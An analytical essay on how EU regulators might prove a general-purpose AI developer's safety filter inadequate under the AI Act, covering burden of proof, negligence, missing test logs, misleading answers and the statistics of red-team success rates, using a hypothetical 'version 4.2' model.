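A developer acts intentionally if it knows the filter is inadequate and releases the model anyway. Negligence is easier to prove. In a 2023 case about a German property company's data protection fine, the Court of Justice held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if its managers knew nothing about the conduct. If judges apply that test to AI, the developer of version 4.2 could not defend itself by showing that the August warning never reached the chief executive.

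The developer's response to the warning would matter more. Suppose its staff reproduced the weakness, retrained the filter, and tested the repair with 500 new attacks before release. If attackers later found a way around the repair, the filter might still have been inadequate, but the developer would have a strong argument that it was not negligent. The Commission could order improvements even if it could not fine the developer. A finding of negligence would be much easier to defend if the warning had sat unread in the mailbox the developer advertised for such reports.

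A developer can also be negligent in its testing. If a team knew that the August test used version 4.1 but let the company present it as a test of version 4.2, the team made a mistake that a simple check would have prevented.

### Providers that do not follow the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance".

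In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects providers that do not adhere to the Code of Practice to report their compliance measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

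This shifts the evidential burden to the provider. If a provider outside the Code says only that its safeguards are "industry-leading", the AI Office can reject the explanation without proving that the safeguards are bad. It could even argue that submitting nothing breaches the duty to demonstrate compliance.

The legal burden of proof in a case about a fine probably stays with the Commission. Article 55 is less explicit than the competition rules, which state when a company must prove a defense, such as that a restrictive agreement benefits consumers. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* cannot fill that gap, since they state that they are not legally binding.

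The best counterargument comes from data protection law, which requires organizations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. After hackers stole personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. The court also held that the theft alone did not show the measures were inadequate. The AI Act also uses the word "demonstrate", which could have the same effect. However, the Bulgarian case was a claim for compensation, and judges may hesitate to extend the rule to fines.

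Signing the Code does not shift the burden of proof to the European Commission. Only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, which the Commission would have to rebut. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. The developer of version 4.2 can therefore explain its compliance more easily, but the AI Office can still find that its filter was inadequate.

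### When the company has to prove its case

British workplace law puts more of the legal burden on the company. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 40, once the prosecution has proved that people were exposed to a risk, the accused has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, but only to the standard of more likely than not. The Court of Appeal accepted the rule in 2002, partly because a company usually knows best what it could have done.

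Under a similar rule for AI, the AI Office would have to prove that version 4.2 gave users dangerous help. The developer would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have prevented more of that help. The developer might show that every stricter setting blocked thousands of harmless medical questions, or that a better filter made answers unacceptably slow. These facts are in the developer's own files, so the rule would spare the AI Office a long search. But a developer with a good filter and poor records could lose. This rule is easier to justify for an order to improve a safeguard than for a punishment.

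In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual advertising claim before they make it. A company that cites a particular kind of support, such as a test, must have it. The FTC has to prove that the support was missing, but not that the claim was false.

This question is much easier for a regulator to answer about version 4.2. On 1 September the developer had an August test of version 4.1 in which none of 300 attempts got through, and possibly a July test in which 9 of 300 did. If nobody had checked whether the August result carried over to version 4.2, the developer had weak support for a claim about that version. A favorable test in December would not change what the developer knew when it made the announcement.

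The FTC has applied the rule to AI. In 2025 it alleged that Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. The settlement requires the company to have reliable evidence when it makes such claims and to keep that evidence. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over its claim that serious errors occurred less than once in 100,000 outputs. Because both cases settled, no court weighed the evidence. Both also concerned accuracy, which is easier to test than a safeguard that people are trying to defeat.

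The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices has a similar rule for advertising to consumers. National courts or authorities can ask a trader for evidence of a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. If the developer of version 4.2 advertised its number to consumers, a national authority might therefore be able to prove the claim misleading more easily than the AI Office could prove a breach of the AI Act.

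### Missing records and misleading answers

If the AI Office asks for the August attack log and the developer says it no longer exists, the AI Office might draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the log would have hurt the developer's case. EU competition law allows something close to this. The European Union's note quotes a judgment under which the court may treat a point as proved if one side's evidence is strong enough to require an explanation and the other side gives none. The AI Office would still need its own evidence first, such as a tester's message describing successful attacks in August.

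In US federal courts, a judge may presume that a lost electronic record was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. If the party was careless, the judge can order no more than is needed to repair the harm to the other side.

A good argument supports a general presumption against developers without logs. Developers control the records and can keep them cheaply, and without a presumption, a developer with a damaging log is better off deleting it. But a missing log is evidence of a bad result only if developers with bad results lose their logs more often. Suppose they lose them 30% of the time, while developers with good results lose them 10% of the time. A missing log then triples the odds that the result was bad. If the AI Office had thought good and bad results equally likely, it would now put the chance of a bad one at 75%. If a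 small company has never kept logs of any test, a missing log is no evidence of a bad result.

Small companies also risk losing a larger share of their revenue, because the upper limit on fines is never below €15 million. That is 75% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €20 million a year. Fines have to be proportionate, but a presumption of guilt would make even a proportionate fine hard to contest. Large companies can also have innocent gaps in their records, for example because a server failed or staff deleted conversations to comply with privacy law. As long as no rule clearly requires developers to keep attack logs, it would be unfair to presume guilt because they did not keep them.

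A fairer rule would be to give a developer no credit for a test it cannot document. The AI Office would treat the claim of 300 blocked attempts as unsupported and run its own test, without assuming that attacks had got through. This rule would apply to companies of every size, because any company can avoid advertising a number it cannot back up. If the developer deleted the test log after a request that named it, the AI Office should go further and presume that the log was damaging to the developer's claim. If the developer can document that the log was lost by accident, the AI Office should infer nothing from the loss, provided that the developer does not rely on the lost test.

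Fines for misleading answers protect the AI Office when it cannot prove what a missing record contained. In competition law, the maximum fine for breaking a seal is 1% of turnover, compared with 10% for a cartel. The AI Act sets the same maximum for a misleading answer as for inadequate safeguards, so lying does not lower the maximum fine a developer faces. The E.ON case also shows that a regulator may not have to prove what the misconduct hid, since the Commission did not have to show that anybody had entered the sealed room.

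A truthful statement that a log does not exist is not misleading. A developer's claim that it had never kept logs would be misleading if an engineer had deleted them in October. Calling the August exercise "our test of version 4.2" would also be misleading if the team had used version 4.1. The AI Office would need only the answer, the test record and evidence of at least negligence. It would not have to decide how good the filter was.

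Under Article 7(3) of the implementing regulation, a developer's written reply to preliminary findings must also be correct, complete and not misleading. It is less clear that a false reply can lead to a fine, because Article 101 lists the ground for such a fine alongside formal information requests under Article 91. The AI Office can avoid this uncertainty by repeating its most important questions in a formal request.

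A misleading answer can also undo a decision in the developer's favor. Article 6(2) lets the Commission reopen a closed case if it based the closing decision on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, even if the error was an honest mistake. Suppose the Commission closes the case in June 2027 because it believes the August test covered version 4.2, and a whistleblower reveals the real version number in November. The Commission can then reopen the case, but it can impose a fine only within the limitation period. It can also reopen a case if a developer breaks binding commitments, if the measures the developer took do not work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

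Almost every file is incomplete in some way, so a developer might fear that its case could always be reopened. The words "based on" offer some protection, since a forgotten email about an unrelated filter played no part in the decision and would not justify reopening it.

### Why 1.6% is not a standard of proof

A filter with a true failure rate of 1% would let through six or more of 200 attempts, as version 4.2 did in December, only about 1.6% of the time. That is the chance of such a result if the developer's claim is true. A standard of proof concerns the chance that the claim is false, given this result and everything else in the file. Mistaking the 1.6% for the chance that the claim is true would make the evidence against it seem to satisfy almost any standard.

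Suppose the AI Office ran the same test on 1,000 filters, all advertised with a failure rate of 1%. The number of mistakes depends on how many of the filters are really worse:

| Filters that really fail 3% of the time | Bad filters with six or more successes | Good filters with six or more successes | Share of those results that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 56 | 14 | 20% |
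| 10 of 1,000 | 6 | 16 | About 74% |

Both rows use the same 1.6%, but in the second row most of the accused developers would have told the truth. The AI Office chose version 4.2 because an outside tester had reported 12 successes in 200. That report makes a false alarm less likely, but how much less depends on the disputed grading and configuration.

The 1.6% also accounts only for chance. No calculation based on six successes includes the risk that the experts graded an answer wrongly or reached the wrong server.

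The later test, in which 30 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, makes chance a much less likely explanation. A filter with a true failure rate of 1% would let through 30 or more attempts less than once in a million such tests. The AI Office could then focus on whether the experts had tested the right filter and graded the answers correctly.

### Decisions the version 4.2 file would support

| Decision | October 2026: the tester's report | December 2026: 6 successes in 200 | April 2027: 30 in 1,000, against 8 for a competitor's filter |
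|---|---|---|---|
| Interim order | Only if experts confirm dangerous answers from the version on sale | Yes, if the answers gave serious help and the weakness remains | Possible, but urgency is harder to claim after months of waiting |
| Order to improve the filter | No, without an official evaluation | Probably, if the current filter has the same weakness | Yes, on the same condition |
| Fine for inadequate safeguards | No | No | Only with proof of a breach and of intent or negligence |
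| Finding that the 99-in-100 claim was false | No | More likely than not, if the grading holds up | Yes, if the configuration and grading hold up |

The official tests used the September configuration, so they can support a fine for what the developer did in September. An order to improve the filter concerns the version in use now, so if the developer repaired the filter in October, the AI Office has to test the repaired version before it orders improvements. That test could be shorter if the configuration history showed exactly what changed.

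An interim order in October would depend mainly on the 12 disputed answers. If two experts found that one of these answers contained working instructions for a weapon that could kill hundreds of people, and the filter log showed that the answer came from version 4.2, the Commission could have a prima facie case without knowing the failure rate. A temporary restriction on the riskiest topics would probably be enough, and would harm the developer far less than a ban if the finding turned out to be wrong.

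By April the Commission could be confident that the number was wrong and that a better filter existed. Neither fact proves negligence, especially if the competitor had kept its filter secret. To justify a fine, the Commission would need other evidence, such as a record showing that staff reproduced the weakness in August and released version 4.2 without repairing it. If that record is missing and the developer offers a plausible account of what its staff did, the Commission should not impose the fine but can still order the developer to repair the filter.
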